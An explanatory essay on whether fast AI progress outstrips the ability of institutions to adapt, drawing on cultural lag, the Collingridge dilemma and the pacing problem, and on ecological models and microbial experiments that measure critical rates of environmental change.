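# The Speed of AI Progress and the Capacity of Institutions to Adapt

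## What does it mean to say that speed is the danger?

The danger from a new technology may depend on how quickly it arrives as well as on what it can do. People who hold this view about artificial intelligence (AI) compare how fast AI systems improve and spread with how fast laws, courts, schools, firms and professions adjust to them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment of general-purpose AI by an international group of experts, states that the best systems improve significantly from month to month, while major legislation typically takes years to draft, negotiate and implement.

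The comparison is much older than AI. The sociologist William Ogburn made it about factory machinery in 1922, and the economic historian Karl Polanyi made it about sheep farming in 1944. Legal scholars later applied it to biotechnology and the internet. Ecologists have a related theory about how fast an environment can change before its species die out.

### Terms

The *capability level* is what AI systems can do at a given date, regardless of how they got there. If the best system on 1 March can find security flaws in a web browser, that ability is part of that day's capability level, even if systems a year earlier were far from having it. The *rate of capability growth* is how much the level rises per unit of time on a stated scale. If the best score on a fixed programming test rises from 40 to 60 percent in a year, the rate on that test is 20 percentage points a year. It may be quite different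 on another test.

*Diffusion* is the spread of a capability into actual use. A hospital may own software for three years that can read X-rays before its radiologists rely on it. Diffusion can also be faster than capability growth, since millions of people may start using a system that has not improved.

An *institution* is a lasting set of rules, or an organisation, that coordinates people, such as a workers' compensation scheme, which pays employees injured at work without a lawsuit. *Adaptive capacity* is how fast and how far an institution or a population can adjust to a given change. Most American state legislatures in the 1920s met only every two years, which limited their adaptive capacity however able their members were. *Adaptation lag* is the gap between what present conditions require and what an institution is suited to. For a single event, it is the time between the event and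 an adequate response. A school that still grades take-home essays after its pupils have acquired software that writes them has an adaptation lag until it changes how it assesses pupils.

### Level, rate and gap

People who say that AI is moving too fast often conflate three claims. The *level claim* is that some capabilities are dangerous however slowly they arrive. One example would be a cheap method for making a pathogen that no vaccine or quarantine could stop, because twenty years' notice is of little use if no defence exists. The *rate claim* is that the same capability is more dangerous if it arrives fast. For example, software that imitates any voice threatens banks that identify customers by telephone, and the banks need time to replace that check. The *gap claim* is that the danger depends on the gap between the demands a technology makes and the safeguards in place, which is determined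 by the level, the rate and the starting point together.

A toy calculation separates them. Put demands and safeguards on one scale, starting at D₀ and S₀. Demands grow by r points a year and safeguards by a points a year. After t years the gap is

G(t) = (D₀ − S₀) + (r − a)t,

and a result of zero or less means that the safeguards suffice. Let demands rise from 10 to 30 while safeguards grow by 3 points a year.

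| Case | Safeguards at start | Years until demands reach 30 | Safeguards by then | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast arrival (5 points a year) | 10 | 4 | 22 | 8 |
| Slow arrival (2.5 points a year) | 10 | 8 | 34 | none |
| Fast arrival, better prepared | 18 | 4 | 30 | none |
| Slow arrival, safeguards cannot exceed 25 | 10 | 8 | 25 | 5 |

In the second case, slower arrival removes the gap, as the rate claim predicts. In the third, preparation removes it without a change in speed. In the last, no safeguard above 25 exists, and slow arrival still leaves a gap of 5, as the level claim predicts. Both claims can also be true at once. With the same ceiling of 25, fast arrival produces a gap of 8, which falls to 5 a year after demands stop rising. Speed accounts for three of the eight points and the level for five.

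One capability may reach different countries or industries at different speeds, and comparing them can help test the level, rate and gap claims. Suppose it spreads over two years in one country and ten in another with similar safeguards. Equal lasting harm would support the level claim, while less harm in the slower country would support the rate claim. If the capability spreads equally fast in both and the better-prepared country suffers less, that would support the gap claim, which implies that starting safeguards matter. If the harm later fades as institutions catch up, it probably came from speed. If it persists, the level may be the cause, but the institutions may also have stopped adapting.

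### Change and adjustment before AI

Ogburn called the delay between a technology and the customs and laws suited to it *cultural lag*. He divided culture into a material part, such as tools, factories and goods, and an "adaptive" part, the rules and habits for using them. In modern times the material part usually changes first. According to the memorial essay *William Fielding Ogburn*, he expected it to change ever faster because inventions tend to accumulate exponentially, as each one adds to the stock from which people can make new combinations. Ogburn concluded that lags would pile up.

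Ogburn's main case was industrial accidents in the United States. Under the common law, an injured worker could sue a negligent employer, which suited small workshops with few accidents. Machines and railways then multiplied the injuries, while judges developed defences for employers, including a rule that they were not liable for harm caused by a fellow worker's carelessness. Ogburn dated the need for compensation laws to between 1850 and 1870 and their general adoption to about 1915, a lag of around half a century. Applying later accident rates to the whole period, he estimated 300,000 deaths among men in industrial work between 1870 and 1910. He attributed the delay to infrequent legislative sessions and to class divisions, since workers felt the need for the laws but the whole society had to pass them. Ignorance of the remedy did not explain the delay, because Germany had a compensation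 scheme in 1884.

Critics found the concept of cultural lag subjective. *Theoretical inertia in American sociology*, a study of its reception, attributes its long appeal to a mixture of social criticism and seemingly objective measurement. The critics have a point, because dating the start of a lag requires a judgment about when a law should have existed. This is less of a problem for industrial accidents, where counting from Germany's 1884 law still gives an American lag of about thirty years. Ogburn's looser examples, such as the family lagging behind industry, have no foreign law to count from. His accident comparison also comes close to testing the gap claim, since the United States had nearly twice as many fatal accidents per head as Germany between 1906 and 1910. He cautioned that the late laws could not by themselves explain the difference.

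Ogburn mostly took the pace of invention as given and asked why institutions lagged behind. Polanyi asked what a government achieves by slowing the change. In "Habitation versus Improvement", a chapter of *The Great Transformation* (1944), he discussed the enclosures of Tudor and early Stuart England, when landlords hedged off open fields and commons and often turned ploughland into sheep pasture. Polanyi accepted that this was economic progress. Enclosed land was worth two or three times as much as open land, and the wool supplied a growing cloth industry. But families lost their homes and work immediately, and new employment took time to appear.

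In Polanyi's account, whether those families got through the interval depended on the rate of change compared with the rate of adjustment. From the 1490s to the 1640s, the Crown used statutes and its own courts to fight depopulation. Later historians called the effort futile because enclosure went ahead. Polanyi replied that a measure that fails to stop a development may still slow it, and that England escaped grave damage because the Crown held the pace down to what people could bear. Law & Liberty's *Polanyi Among the Postliberals* calls this almost a mathematical model of relative rates.

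The distinction between the "economic" and the "social" is open to dispute. Hodgson (2016), in *Karl Polanyi on Economy and Society*, criticises the way Polanyi tied the first to motives of material gain and the second to norms of reciprocity and redistribution. A tenant's livelihood is both, which makes it hard to compare the speed of an economic change with the speed of a social adjustment. The historical evidence that the laws slowed enclosure is also weak. Polanyi reported that enclosers' servants often sat on the juries, and that a lord could sometimes escape a penalty by ploughing a single furrow across a pasture. He did not estimate how fast enclosure would have gone without the laws, so his claim that the delay saved England is plausible but not established.

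### Controlling a technology in time

The Tudor Crown could see what enclosure was doing to villages, but governments often lack that knowledge about a new technology. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the resulting dilemma in 1980, in a statement that Genus and Stirling quote in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. People can still control a technology early on, but they know too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are apparent, "control has become costly and slow".

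The second half of the dilemma arises from entrenchment, as a technology becomes harder to alter once people and firms depend on it. Collingridge found the problem worst in projects with long lead times, large units, heavy capital costs and specialised infrastructure, such as nuclear power. He therefore recommended keeping alternatives open and choosing *corrigible* technologies, whose mistakes people can find and repair quickly and cheaply. The dilemma does not strictly require speed, since a slow-moving technology can also become entrenched before anyone understands it. It depends on whether entrenchment happens faster than learning, so the speed of diffusion matters more directly than the growth of capability.

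Some critics thought that Collingridge separated technology from society too sharply. Genus and Stirling add that he did not explain how to identify the people a technology affects, or how those people could gain influence over powerful interests. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, treats the tension between knowledge and control as deeper than he described, with people knowing too little about a technology early on and finding it hard to change later. This matters for proposals to slow a technology down, because extra time helps only if someone uses it to learn.

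The essay *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma and Technological Determinism* (2018) calls the dilemma a restatement of the *pacing problem*, with an implied case for early control. Legal scholars use the term "pacing problem" for technology changing faster than the law. Gary Marchant, who set out the problem in 2011, gave it two causes. First, lawmakers often write laws as if circumstances won't change. In 1990, for example, the US Congress imposed a graduated series of requirements on states with too much ozone in their air. It tied these requirements to the ozone standard then in force, although the same law required regular reviews of that standard. The environmental regulator revised the standard in 1997, and the requirements no longer made sense. Second, lawmaking has slowed. American agencies must produce more and more analysis to justify a rule and defend it in court, a condition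 known as *ossification*.

AI offers a current example of a rule tied to a changing technology. Some governance schemes set a developer's duties according to how much computing power was used to train a model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that developers can now also raise capabilities by using more computing power when the model answers, which may make thresholds based on training less effective.

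Bennett Moses (2007), in *Recurring Dilemmas*, objects to describing law and technology as being in a race, because this treats both as having a measurable degree of progress. The single scale in the toy calculation has the same weakness. She replaces the race with four problems: a new activity may need special rules, it may be unclear how old rules apply, old rules may cover too much or too little, and the reason for a rule may have disappeared. None of these problems requires rapid change. In vitro fertilisation made it possible for an embryo to exist outside the body, and questions about its legal status would have arisen however slowly clinics adopted the technique.

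Dickinson (2026) raises a different objection in *Law Proofing the Future*. He agrees that rulemaking has ossified but denies that legislators should try to keep pace with technology. In his view, general law on fraud, contract and injury already covers most new harms, and judges can extend it case by case. Special statutes may lock in early designs and protect large firms. After Mississippi required social media platforms to verify users' ages, the small platform Bluesky stopped operating in the state. Dickinson's argument is strongest for harms that a court can identify and compensate afterwards. But courts can be slow too. In the 2001 Microsoft antitrust case, American appeal judges ruled on conduct that was six years old, a period they said "seems like an eternity in the computer industry".

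### From strain to a limit

The toy calculation assumes that safeguards grow at a fixed speed. The Roots of Progress' *Do we get better or worse at adapting to change?* argues instead that societies now detect hazards earlier and respond to them faster, so adaptation may speed up too. The essay acknowledges that its examples are not a full survey, but the logical point still holds, because the gap depends on r − a, and a can rise. Ogburn, Polanyi, Collingridge and Marchant give no figure for how far it can rise.

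Ecology adds the idea of a *critical rate of change*, the fastest sustained change that a population can follow without collapsing. When change is slower than this, the population lags behind its environment but survives under strain, whereas faster change leaves it too far behind to survive. *Rate-Induced Transitions in Networked Complex Adaptive Systems* (Vasconcelos, Marquitti and colleagues, 2023) models a related effect, in which a system collapses once outside conditions change fast enough, even though it has a stable state under every one of those conditions. As illustrations, the paper suggests that financial crises and disruptive technologies may cause such collapses in societies.

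Ogburn came closest to this idea. He thought that accumulated lags might eventually give way all at once, in what people call a revolution, but he had no way to predict when. A critical rate would provide one. It would also change how much damage a given increase in speed does. If faster change only adds strain, going from 3 to 4 units a year does about as much damage as going from 4 to 5. But if the critical rate is 4.5, institutions survive the first increase and fail after the second.

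## Why can a population survive slow change but not fast change?

A population of animals or plants evolves faster the further it falls behind its environment, because natural selection then more strongly favours the individuals that are least behind. The safeguards in the toy calculation, by contrast, adapt at a fixed speed. The population can therefore follow a steadily changing environment at a constant distance. But being behind also raises the death rate. If the distance is too large, deaths exceed births, and the population dies out even if it is evolving as fast as its environment is changing.

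Michael Lynch and Russell Lande turned this reasoning into a mathematical model in 1993, and Reinhard Bürger and Lynch extended it in 1995. *Rapid evolution of quantitative traits* (Kopp and Matuszewski, 2013) reviews the many versions that followed. The model's formula for the critical rate of change shows which properties of a population raise or lower that rate.

### The moving-optimum model

The model follows one trait that many genes influence, such as the date a bird lays its eggs. One value of the trait, the optimum, gives the best chance of surviving and reproducing. Great tits, for example, feed caterpillars to their chicks, so the best laying date is one that puts hungry chicks in the nest when caterpillars are most abundant. Warmer springs bring the caterpillars out earlier, so the best date moves earlier too. Biologists call this a *moving optimum*.

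They measure distance from the optimum in phenotypic standard deviations, which express how much individuals in a population differ. If about two-thirds of the females lay eggs within five days of the average date, one standard deviation is about five days. A change of 0.1 standard deviations per generation would then shift the average date by half a day.

Suppose that the optimum moves by k each generation. Selection and inheritance close a fraction s of the gap between the population's average and the optimum, where

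s = G / (G + Vₛ).

G is the genetic variance, the part of the variation between individuals that offspring inherit. Vₛ measures how gradually survival and reproduction decline with distance from the optimum, so a larger Vₛ means weaker selection. If G is zero, s is also zero, and the population cannot evolve no matter how strong selection is.

Call the gap L. One generation later it is

L(next) = (1 − s) × L + k.

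At first the gap between the population and the optimum is small, so the population evolves slowly and the gap grows. As it grows, the population moves farther each generation, until it moves as far as the optimum does. The gap L stops growing when s × L = k, where s is the fraction of the gap the population closes each generation and k is the distance the optimum moves in that time. The gap therefore settles at L = k/s. A population that closes 2.5 percent of the gap per generation falls 40 generations' worth of change behind before it keeps pace.

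*Mathematical description of continuous time and space replicator-mutator equations* (2024) proves that a fixed lag also arises when several traits evolve at once, although the population may then end up to one side of the optimum's path as well as behind the optimum. Kopp and Matuszewski attribute the sideways shift to genes that affect more than one trait. For instance, selection on laying date might pull body size away from its best value and keep it there. A population can follow the optimum fastest in the directions where it has the most genetic variation.

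### The critical rate

Whether the population survives depends on its growth rate at the lag where it settles. The model assumes that survival and reproduction follow a bell curve around the optimum. The logarithm of a bell curve falls with the square of the distance from its peak, so

log growth rate = r − L² / (2V), where V = Vₛ + G.

Here r is the log growth rate of a population with no lag. It already allows for individuals that differ from the average. At r = 0.5, the population could multiply by about 1.65 each generation if it had enough food and space. At r = 0, it replaces itself. The term L²/(2V) is the *lag load*, the growth that a population loses by being behind.

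Setting the growth rate to zero gives the largest lag that the population can bear, L = √(2Vr). Since the lag settles at k/s, the critical rate is

k_c = s × √(2Vr).

The 2 comes from the factor of one half in the lag load, which also appears in the growth equation in *Global change, life‐history complexity and the potential for evolutionary rescue*. The formula printed in *Quantitative-genetic analysis of directional adaptation suggests low maximum sustainable rates of change* (Pagel, Gardner and Meade, 2025) omits the 2, which makes every critical rate about 29 percent too low.

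Suppose a population has a genetic variance of 0.5 and a total phenotypic variance of 1, so half of the variation is genetic. If V is 20 and r is 0.5, then s = 0.5/20 = 0.025, the critical lag is √20, or about 4.5 standard deviations, and k_c is about 0.11 standard deviations per generation. The population can survive if the change is slower than k_c, but it eventually dies out if the change stays faster.

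| | Slow change (k = 0.05) | Fast change (k = 0.15) |
|---|---|---|
| Lag at which the population settles | 2 | 6 |
| Lag load | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Log growth rate | 0.4 | −0.4 |
| Effect per generation | can grow by 49 percent | shrinks by 33 percent |

Tripling the speed triples the lag but multiplies the lag load by nine. At k = 0.10, just below the limit, the population can still grow by about 10 percent a generation. At k = 0.12, just above it, the population shrinks by about 7 percent a generation.

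In the fast case, the population eventually evolves at 0.15 standard deviations per generation, exactly as fast as the optimum moves. Kopp and Matuszewski stress that such a population usually has plenty of genetic variation until the last stages of the collapse. It dies out because even its best-adapted members are so far from the optimum that they leave too few offspring.

### When the change stops

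The formula assumes that the optimum keeps moving forever. Most real changes end, and a population may survive a change faster than k_c if it ends soon enough. Suppose the optimum in the worked case moves nine standard deviations in total and then stops.

| Speed per generation | Generations of change | Largest lag | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 180 | 2.0 | Never shrinks |
| 0.15 | 60 | 4.7 | Loses about 18 percent, then recovers |
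| 0.30 | 30 | 6.4 | Loses about 99.8 percent, then recovers if any are left |
| All at once | 1 | 9.0 | Fewer than one in ten million left |

The second population faces change above the critical rate and shrinks for seven generations. After the optimum stops moving, the population evolves close enough to it to grow again. This is *evolutionary rescue*, the survival of a declining population because it evolves fast enough. If the optimum had kept moving at 0.15, rescue would have been impossible.

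The total size of the change also matters. If the optimum moves less than 4.5 standard deviations in total, this population never shrinks, even if the whole change comes in one generation. Speed determines survival only when the change is larger than the critical lag. *Fast environmental change and eco-evolutionary feedbacks can drive regime shifts in ecosystems* similarly reports that the collapse of an evolving population under environmental stress depends on both how fast the stress rises and how high it gets.

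Simulations that include chance events also have a critical speed even when the change eventually stops. In *Demographic feedbacks during evolutionary rescue can slow or speed adaptive evolution*, the researchers moved the optimum ten units, stopped it, and searched for the speed at which populations were as likely to survive as to die out. Kopp and Matuszewski asked how much faster the change could be if a population only had to keep at least 50 members for 50 generations. The limit rose by about 30 percent in large populations but hardly at all in small ones, because they had few members to lose.

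*Adaptation in general temporally changing environments* (2020) compares optimums that slow down, move at a steady speed or speed up. The lag load eventually disappears if the optimum keeps slowing. If the optimum keeps accelerating, the lag load grows without limit and every population in the model eventually dies out. A population that copes with the current speed may therefore still fail if the speed keeps rising.

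### Why weak selection can be more dangerous

In a constant environment, a population is safer when selection is weak, meaning that poorly adapted individuals survive and reproduce only slightly less than others. But when the optimum keeps moving, weak selection also makes the population slower to follow it.

Since s = G/V, the critical rate k_c equals G × √(2r/V), so it falls as V rises. In the worked case, if the optimum moves at 0.08 per generation and V = 20, the lag settles at 3.2 and the lag load at about 0.26, so the population survives. Raising V to 80 weakens selection. Each unit of lag does less harm, and the critical lag doubles to about 8.9. But the population closes only 0.6 percent of the gap each generation, so the lag settles at 12.8. The lag load is then about 1.02, twice what the population can bear.

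This happens because evolution depends on *relative* fitness, or how much better some individuals do than others, while population growth depends on *absolute* fitness, the number of offspring that individuals leave on average. On a gentle fitness slope, individuals with similar traits differ little in fitness, so a population has to lose a lot of fitness before the differences are large enough to make it evolve at the required speed. Kopp and Matuszewski call this a "slippery slope".

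Very strong selection also lowers the critical rate, because it kills many individuals that differ only slightly from the optimum and so reduces r. The critical rate is therefore highest when selection is strong but not extreme. However, populations under weak selection tend to hold more genetic variation, which raises G and may offset some or all of the danger.

### How a population can seem to keep pace until it collapses

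The lag takes many generations to build up, and during that time the trait and the number of individuals may show no sign of a problem. Suppose the population in the worked case lives in a habitat with room for 1,000 individuals, and its optimum starts moving at 0.15 per generation. After 30 generations its lag is 3.2, but it still produces enough surviving offspring to grow by 28 percent a generation, so the habitat stays full. An observer would still count 1,000 individuals and would see the trait changing in the right direction at an increasing speed.

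The population starts to shrink only when the lag passes the critical value, after about 54 generations. By then the trait is changing three-quarters as fast as the optimum, which might look like successful adaptation. The population is extinct by about generation 100. To see the danger in the first 50 generations, a biologist would have to know where the optimum is or measure how much spare growth the population has.

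Real populations may collapse more abruptly than in this calculation, which keeps genetic variance constant. A shrinking population loses genetic variation, so it closes a smaller fraction of the gap each generation and falls further behind.

A population's ability to keep up also depends on the shape of the fitness curve. In the basic model, selection towards the optimum keeps getting stronger with distance, so the lag settles at a constant size at any speed of change, even one fast enough to cause extinction. Garnier, Cotto and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptation to a changing environment*, also examined curves on which selection weakens far from the optimum. On such a curve, falling further behind eventually makes the population evolve more slowly. If the environment changes too fast, the lag grows without limit and the population collapses abruptly. Biologists call this an *evolutionary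 tipping point*.

*Failure of the fittest* (2026) describes a related failure in asexual organisms. When the optimum moves too fast, no individual with the optimal trait remains. Beyond that point, faster change keeps increasing the lag load, which is the fitness lost by trailing the optimum. But the population can't adapt any faster, because its rate of adaptation is determined by the fitness advantage of the best individuals over the average, and that advantage stays constant.

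### Generation time and plasticity

So far this section has measured time in generations, but climate change is measured in years. A critical rate of 0.11 standard deviations per generation is 0.11 per year for an insect that breeds annually and 0.011 per year for a mammal with a ten-year generation. Chevin, Lande and Mace (2010) added generation time to the model in *Adaptation, Plasticity, and Extinction in a Changing Environment*. They note that growth per generation is of a similar order in many kinds of organisms, so slow breeders do not have a higher r to compensate. Species with long generations should therefore tolerate less change per year.

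The same paper added *phenotypic plasticity*, the ability of an individual to adjust its trait directly to its surroundings without any genetic change. A great tit may lay earlier in a warm spring than in a cold one, though its genes are the same in both. Let the optimum shift by B standard deviations for each degree of warming, and let individuals shift by b through plasticity alone. Evolution then only has to supply the difference. For a generation of T years, the critical rate of warming per year is

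k_c / (T × |B − b|).

If plasticity covers three-quarters of the required shift, the population can tolerate warming four times as fast as it could without plasticity. Individuals adjust within their own lifetimes, so this part of the response doesn't require selection over several generations.

Plasticity can lower r, because maintaining the senses or organs that let an animal respond leaves less energy for reproduction. If this reduction is large enough, a moderate amount of plasticity gives the highest critical rate. Chevin and colleagues assume that the response continues in a straight line, but in conditions the species has rarely met, a real response may level off, break down or even push the trait in the wrong direction.

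The straight-line assumption matters a lot when b is close to B, because the formula then divides by a number close to zero. *Quantitative Assessment of the Importance of Phenotypic Plasticity in Adaptation* applied the model to great tits. Pagel and colleagues report that the model predicts the birds could tolerate almost 0.5°C of warming per year with plasticity and 0.028°C without it, so the forecast for this species depends almost entirely on how far plasticity extends. The higher figure implies 10°C of warming in twenty years, and nobody knows whether the birds' response would hold at such temperatures. The lower figure is only slightly above the current global warming rate of about 0.02°C per year.

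### A test with 120,000 simulated populations

Pagel and colleagues asked what limits follow from values typical of wild species, rather than the convenient numbers in the worked case. They simulated 120,000 populations of 1,000 individuals each. They took the variation in the trait, its heritability (the genetic share of that variation) and the supply of new mutations from measurements of real plants and animals. They chose ranges for the strength of selection and the speed of the optimum that produced selection comparable to that in field studies. Each population spent 10,000 generations with a fixed optimum. The optimum then moved at a constant speed until the population died out or another 240,000 generations had passed.

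Only 5.1 percent of the populations lasted to the end, and the median time to extinction was 141 generations. Even these figures overstate survival, because the simulation refilled each population to 1,000 every generation, however few had survived. When Pagel and colleagues counted a population as lost once half its members died in a single generation, the median fell to 47 generations.

The survival figure is a poor guide to how many real species will survive, because it depends heavily on the speeds the researchers chose. In about half of the simulations, the optimum moved by roughly one standard deviation or more per generation, far above any plausible critical rate. The speeds at which populations did survive are more informative. The median survivor followed an optimum that moved 3.1 percent of a standard deviation per generation. Survivors also had about twice the usual supply of mutations,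 and adjusting for this lowered the figure to 1.9 percent. The critical-rate formula gave 2.2 percent for the same populations. If the missing 2 was also missing from that calculation, the correct value is about 3.1 percent. Pagel and colleagues conclude that most species can sustain no more than about 2 to 4 percent.

Bürger and Lynch suggested a typical limit of around 10 percent, though they thought it might be as low as 1 percent. Kopp and Matuszewski treat 10 percent as a rule of thumb, with higher limits possible in large populations with high heritability under strong selection. The worked case, at 11 percent, assumes a heritability of 0.5. In the simulations, heritability was typically about 0.3 and selection was often much weaker, which probably explains most of the difference.

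The simulations also confirm that rapid change in a trait is poor evidence of successful adaptation. Across all the populations, most of which died out, the median rate of change was 5.6 percent of a standard deviation per generation, higher than the median among survivors. Rapid change can result from heavy mortality, as it did in Darwin's finches. During one drought, their average beak size rose by 0.66 standard deviations while 85 percent of the birds died.

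The model behind the 2 to 4 percent range assumes one trait, a constant speed of change, no migration and no plasticity, which limits how far the range applies. Links between traits and random swings in the environment around the trend would probably lower the limit. Plasticity could raise it well above 4 percent for as long as individuals can keep adjusting. The range is best read as an estimate of the speed of change that genetic evolution alone can sustain.

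Pagel and colleagues compared the range with records of 37 wild populations. Twenty-five of these, all birds, had shifted events such as egg-laying earlier, at a median of 2.2 percent of a standard deviation per year. With generations of two to four years, this is about 4 to 9 percent per generation, above the proposed limit. The shift was slower in populations with longer records, and the trend suggested a long-run rate of about 2 to 4 percent per generation. The agreement is encouraging but is weak evidence for the limit, because the records don't show how fast the populations could have changed before declining. Some or all of the change may also be plastic, and the simulations omit plasticity.

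### Evidence from wild animals

A more direct approach is to measure whether wild animals are lagging. In *Adaptive responses of animals to climate change are most likely insufficient*, Radchuk, Reed and colleagues (2019) searched 10,090 abstracts for studies that recorded the climate, a trait and the strength of selection on that trait over at least six years. They found 71 datasets on 17 species, almost all of them birds. Pagel and colleagues took their 37 records from this collection, so the two papers are not independent field evidence.

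Temperatures at the study sites rose by about 0.04°C per year, and the timing of events such as breeding moved earlier by 0.26 standard deviations per degree. Selection continued to favour individuals that bred even earlier, and the strength of this selection showed no overall trend over the years. The moving-optimum model predicts this pattern for a population that follows its environment at a constant lag.

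Radchuk and colleagues compared that lag with the critical lag for 13 species to judge whether it was dangerous. The actual lag was larger in nine of them, which implies a shrinking population, but only if selection around the optimum is weak. They had no measurements of the strength of this selection for the 13 species, so they used values from other species.

The same field data can imply that a population is safe or shrinking, depending on V, the missing measurement. In the model, the actual lag is the measured strength of selection multiplied by V, while the critical lag grows only with the square root of V. Radchuk and colleagues measured an average selection strength of 0.159. If V is 20, the lag is 3.2, below the critical value of 4.5, and the population is safe. If V is 51, the lag is 8.1, above the critical value of 7.1, and the population is shrinking. Their result is a reason for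 concern about these birds, but it does not show that nine species are on course for extinction.

Even a well-measured lag may not reduce a population. Phillip Gienapp and colleagues applied the moving-optimum model to Dutch great tits and concluded that even mild climate change would bring them close to their critical rate. But *Impacts of limits to adaptation on population and community persistence* (Chevin and Bridle, 2025) reports that the mismatch in laying dates in a Dutch population substantially reduced the number of young without reducing population growth. The surviving young faced less competition, so more of them lived to breed the following season. Great tits produce far more young than they need to replace themselves, and this surplus made up for the losses from laying late. A species with a smaller surplus might have declined.

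Chevin and Bridle also explain why such questions are hard to settle in the field. Extinction is partly a matter of chance, so researchers must follow many replicate populations for many generations. They also cannot control the environment, so a population may recover because conditions improved rather than because it evolved. Most direct tests are therefore done in the laboratory, usually with microbes.

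## What have experiments on fast and slow change found?

Researchers can keep hundreds of populations of microbes at once, worsen their conditions at a chosen speed and count how many populations survive. Many bacteria divide within hours, so an experiment lasting a few weeks covers many generations. Researchers can also freeze a population and revive it later to compare it with its descendants.

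Most of these experiments measure how often evolutionary rescue happens. Alexander, Martin and colleagues (2014), in *Evolutionary rescue*, count only recovery through genetic adaptation, not survival through migration or plasticity. Bell (2017), in *Evolutionary Rescue*, adds that some individuals must more than replace themselves, not just do better than others. If ordinary cells leave 0.5 descendants each and a mutant leaves 0.9, the mutant's share of the population grows, but both types die out. A mutant that leaves 1.1 can rescue the population. The population then typically shrinks while the ordinary cells die off, and grows again as the mutant's descendants take over.

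The rescuing variant may come from *standing variation*, the genetic differences that existed before conditions changed, or from mutations that arise afterwards. The speed of change can affect these two sources in opposite ways.

### An antibiotic raised at three speeds

Lindsey, Gallie and colleagues (2013), in *Evolutionary rescue from extinction is contingent on a lower rate*, exposed 1,255 populations of the gut bacterium *E. coli* to rifampicin, an antibiotic that disables the enzyme bacteria use to copy their genes into RNA. One of three groups received the full dose at once. For the other two, the researchers raised the dose to the same final level over many transfers to fresh medium, either moderately fast or gradually.

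Bell reports that very few populations survived the sudden dose, most survived the gradual rise, and survival under the moderate rise was in between. If only the level of the drug mattered, the three groups should have done equally well. However, the experiment does not measure a critical rate, because it compared only three schedules, and one of them was a single jump rather than a fast, steady rise.

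Part of the explanation is that slow change leaves more cells alive in which a useful mutation can arise. A population of one million cells that halves every generation will produce only about one million more cells before it disappears. A population that stays at one million for 100 generations produces 100 million, so a useful mutation has a hundred times as many chances to appear.

Slow change also made different mutations useful. The few survivors of the sudden dose had a single mutation in a gene for the enzyme that rifampicin targets. After a gradual rise in dose, resistant bacteria usually had two or more mutations. The earlier mutations spread because they protected cells at low doses, and the later ones extended that protection to higher doses.

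Lindsey and colleagues tested this explanation by engineering bacteria that each carried only one of the mutations. According to the University of Washington, where they did the work, some of the mutations helped only at low doses and could not save a population at the highest doses. The researchers also rebuilt the combinations and found that the effect of one mutation depended strongly on which others the cell already had, and that the most resistant bacteria could evolve only through a particular sequence of less resistant ones. They concluded that "rapid environmental change closes off paths that are accessible under gradual change".

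A rough calculation shows how much the intermediate step can matter. Suppose full resistance needs two mutations, and each appears once in 100 million cell divisions. Both will appear in the same division only once in 10 million billion divisions. But if the first mutation protects cells at a low dose, its carriers may multiply to a billion before the dose rises, and about ten of them will also have the second mutation.

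In the moving-optimum model, a population can always evolve towards the optimum, and fast change drives it extinct by making it lag too far behind. In the rifampicin experiment, the sudden dose also removed the intermediate conditions in which partly useful mutations could spread, an effect the model does not include. *Effects of rapid environmental change on evolution*, Gallie's early account of the project, likewise reports a wider variety of mutations among survivors of the slower treatments.

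Experiments on other organisms give partial support. In one that Bell describes, algae adapted to a rapid loss of phosphate through a few mutations of large effect, and to a slower loss through more mutations of smaller effect. In another, researchers grew yeast in various concentrations of salt before moving it to a lethal one. Earlier exposure to high but survivable concentrations made rescue more common in baker's yeast but not in a closely related wild species. The researchers tentatively suggested that the two species differed because baker's yeast tolerated much more salt to begin with.

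### How large can each step be?

Brepoels, Appermans and colleagues (2022), in *Antibiotic Cycling Affects Resistance Evolution Independently of Collateral Sensitivity*, exposed *Salmonella* to another antibiotic, cefotaxime, and raised the dose in steps of different sizes. The largest steps each equalled the *inhibitory dose*, which is the lowest dose that stops the original strain from growing, and the smallest were one-sixteenth of that. Every population was meant to reach four times the inhibitory dose.

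Eight of the 25 populations on the steepest schedule died out before reaching the final dose, while all 19 on the gentler schedules survived. The researchers started with five populations on the steepest schedule. After three died, they added 20 more to check that the result was not a fluke, and five of those died too. A difference this large would arise by chance about one time in 20 if one counts only the added populations, and about one time in 150 if one counts all 25.

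This is good evidence that a large step can be fatal, but weaker evidence about the effect of speed. The steepest schedule began at the full inhibitory dose and the gentler ones began below it, so populations on the steepest schedule had no chance to adapt to a survivable dose first. The researchers also waited for each population to adapt before raising the dose again, so no population could fail because the next step came too soon.

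In *Adaptive Laboratory Evolution of Antibiotic Resistance Using Different Selection Regimes*, Jahn, Munck and colleagues (2017) instead raised the antibiotic dose for *E. coli* every day, whether or not the bacteria had adapted. The daily increase was 100, 50 or 25 percent, and each rate was tested on 24 lineages, eight for each of three antibiotics. All the lineages started below the inhibitory dose and reached it on the fourth day. The researchers then recorded which lineages reached the *clinical breakpoint*, the dose doctors use to classify an infection as resistant.

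| Daily increase | Day the dose reached the breakpoint | Lineages that reached it | Scheduled dose on day 14, compared with day 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 percent | 7 | 4 of 24 | 1,024 times |
| 50 percent | 9 | 24 of 24 | 58 times |
| 25 percent | About 14 | 24 of 24 | 9 times |

Speeds can be compared fairly at the breakpoint because the dose there is the same on every schedule. Doubling the dose each day killed most lineages before they reached the breakpoint, while raising it by 50 percent a day killed none by then. Survival therefore fell sharply somewhere between the two speeds, as one would expect near a critical rate. The schedules continued after the breakpoint, and every lineage on the two faster ones died before the experiment ended on day 14. Deaths after the breakpoint are harder to interpret because the faster schedules also led to much higher doses.

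A comparison group helps to separate speed from dose. Each day, Jahn and colleagues grew the lineages in this group at ten doses and carried forward cells from the highest dose at which they grew well, so the dose rose only as fast as the bacteria adapted. With the antibiotic amikacin, the last surviving lineages on the doubling schedule grew at 32 milligrams per litre on day 8 and died when the dose doubled again. By day 14, lineages in the comparison group tolerated 512 milligrams per litre on average. The strain could evolve to survive far more than the dose that killed those on the doubling schedule, but it needed more time.

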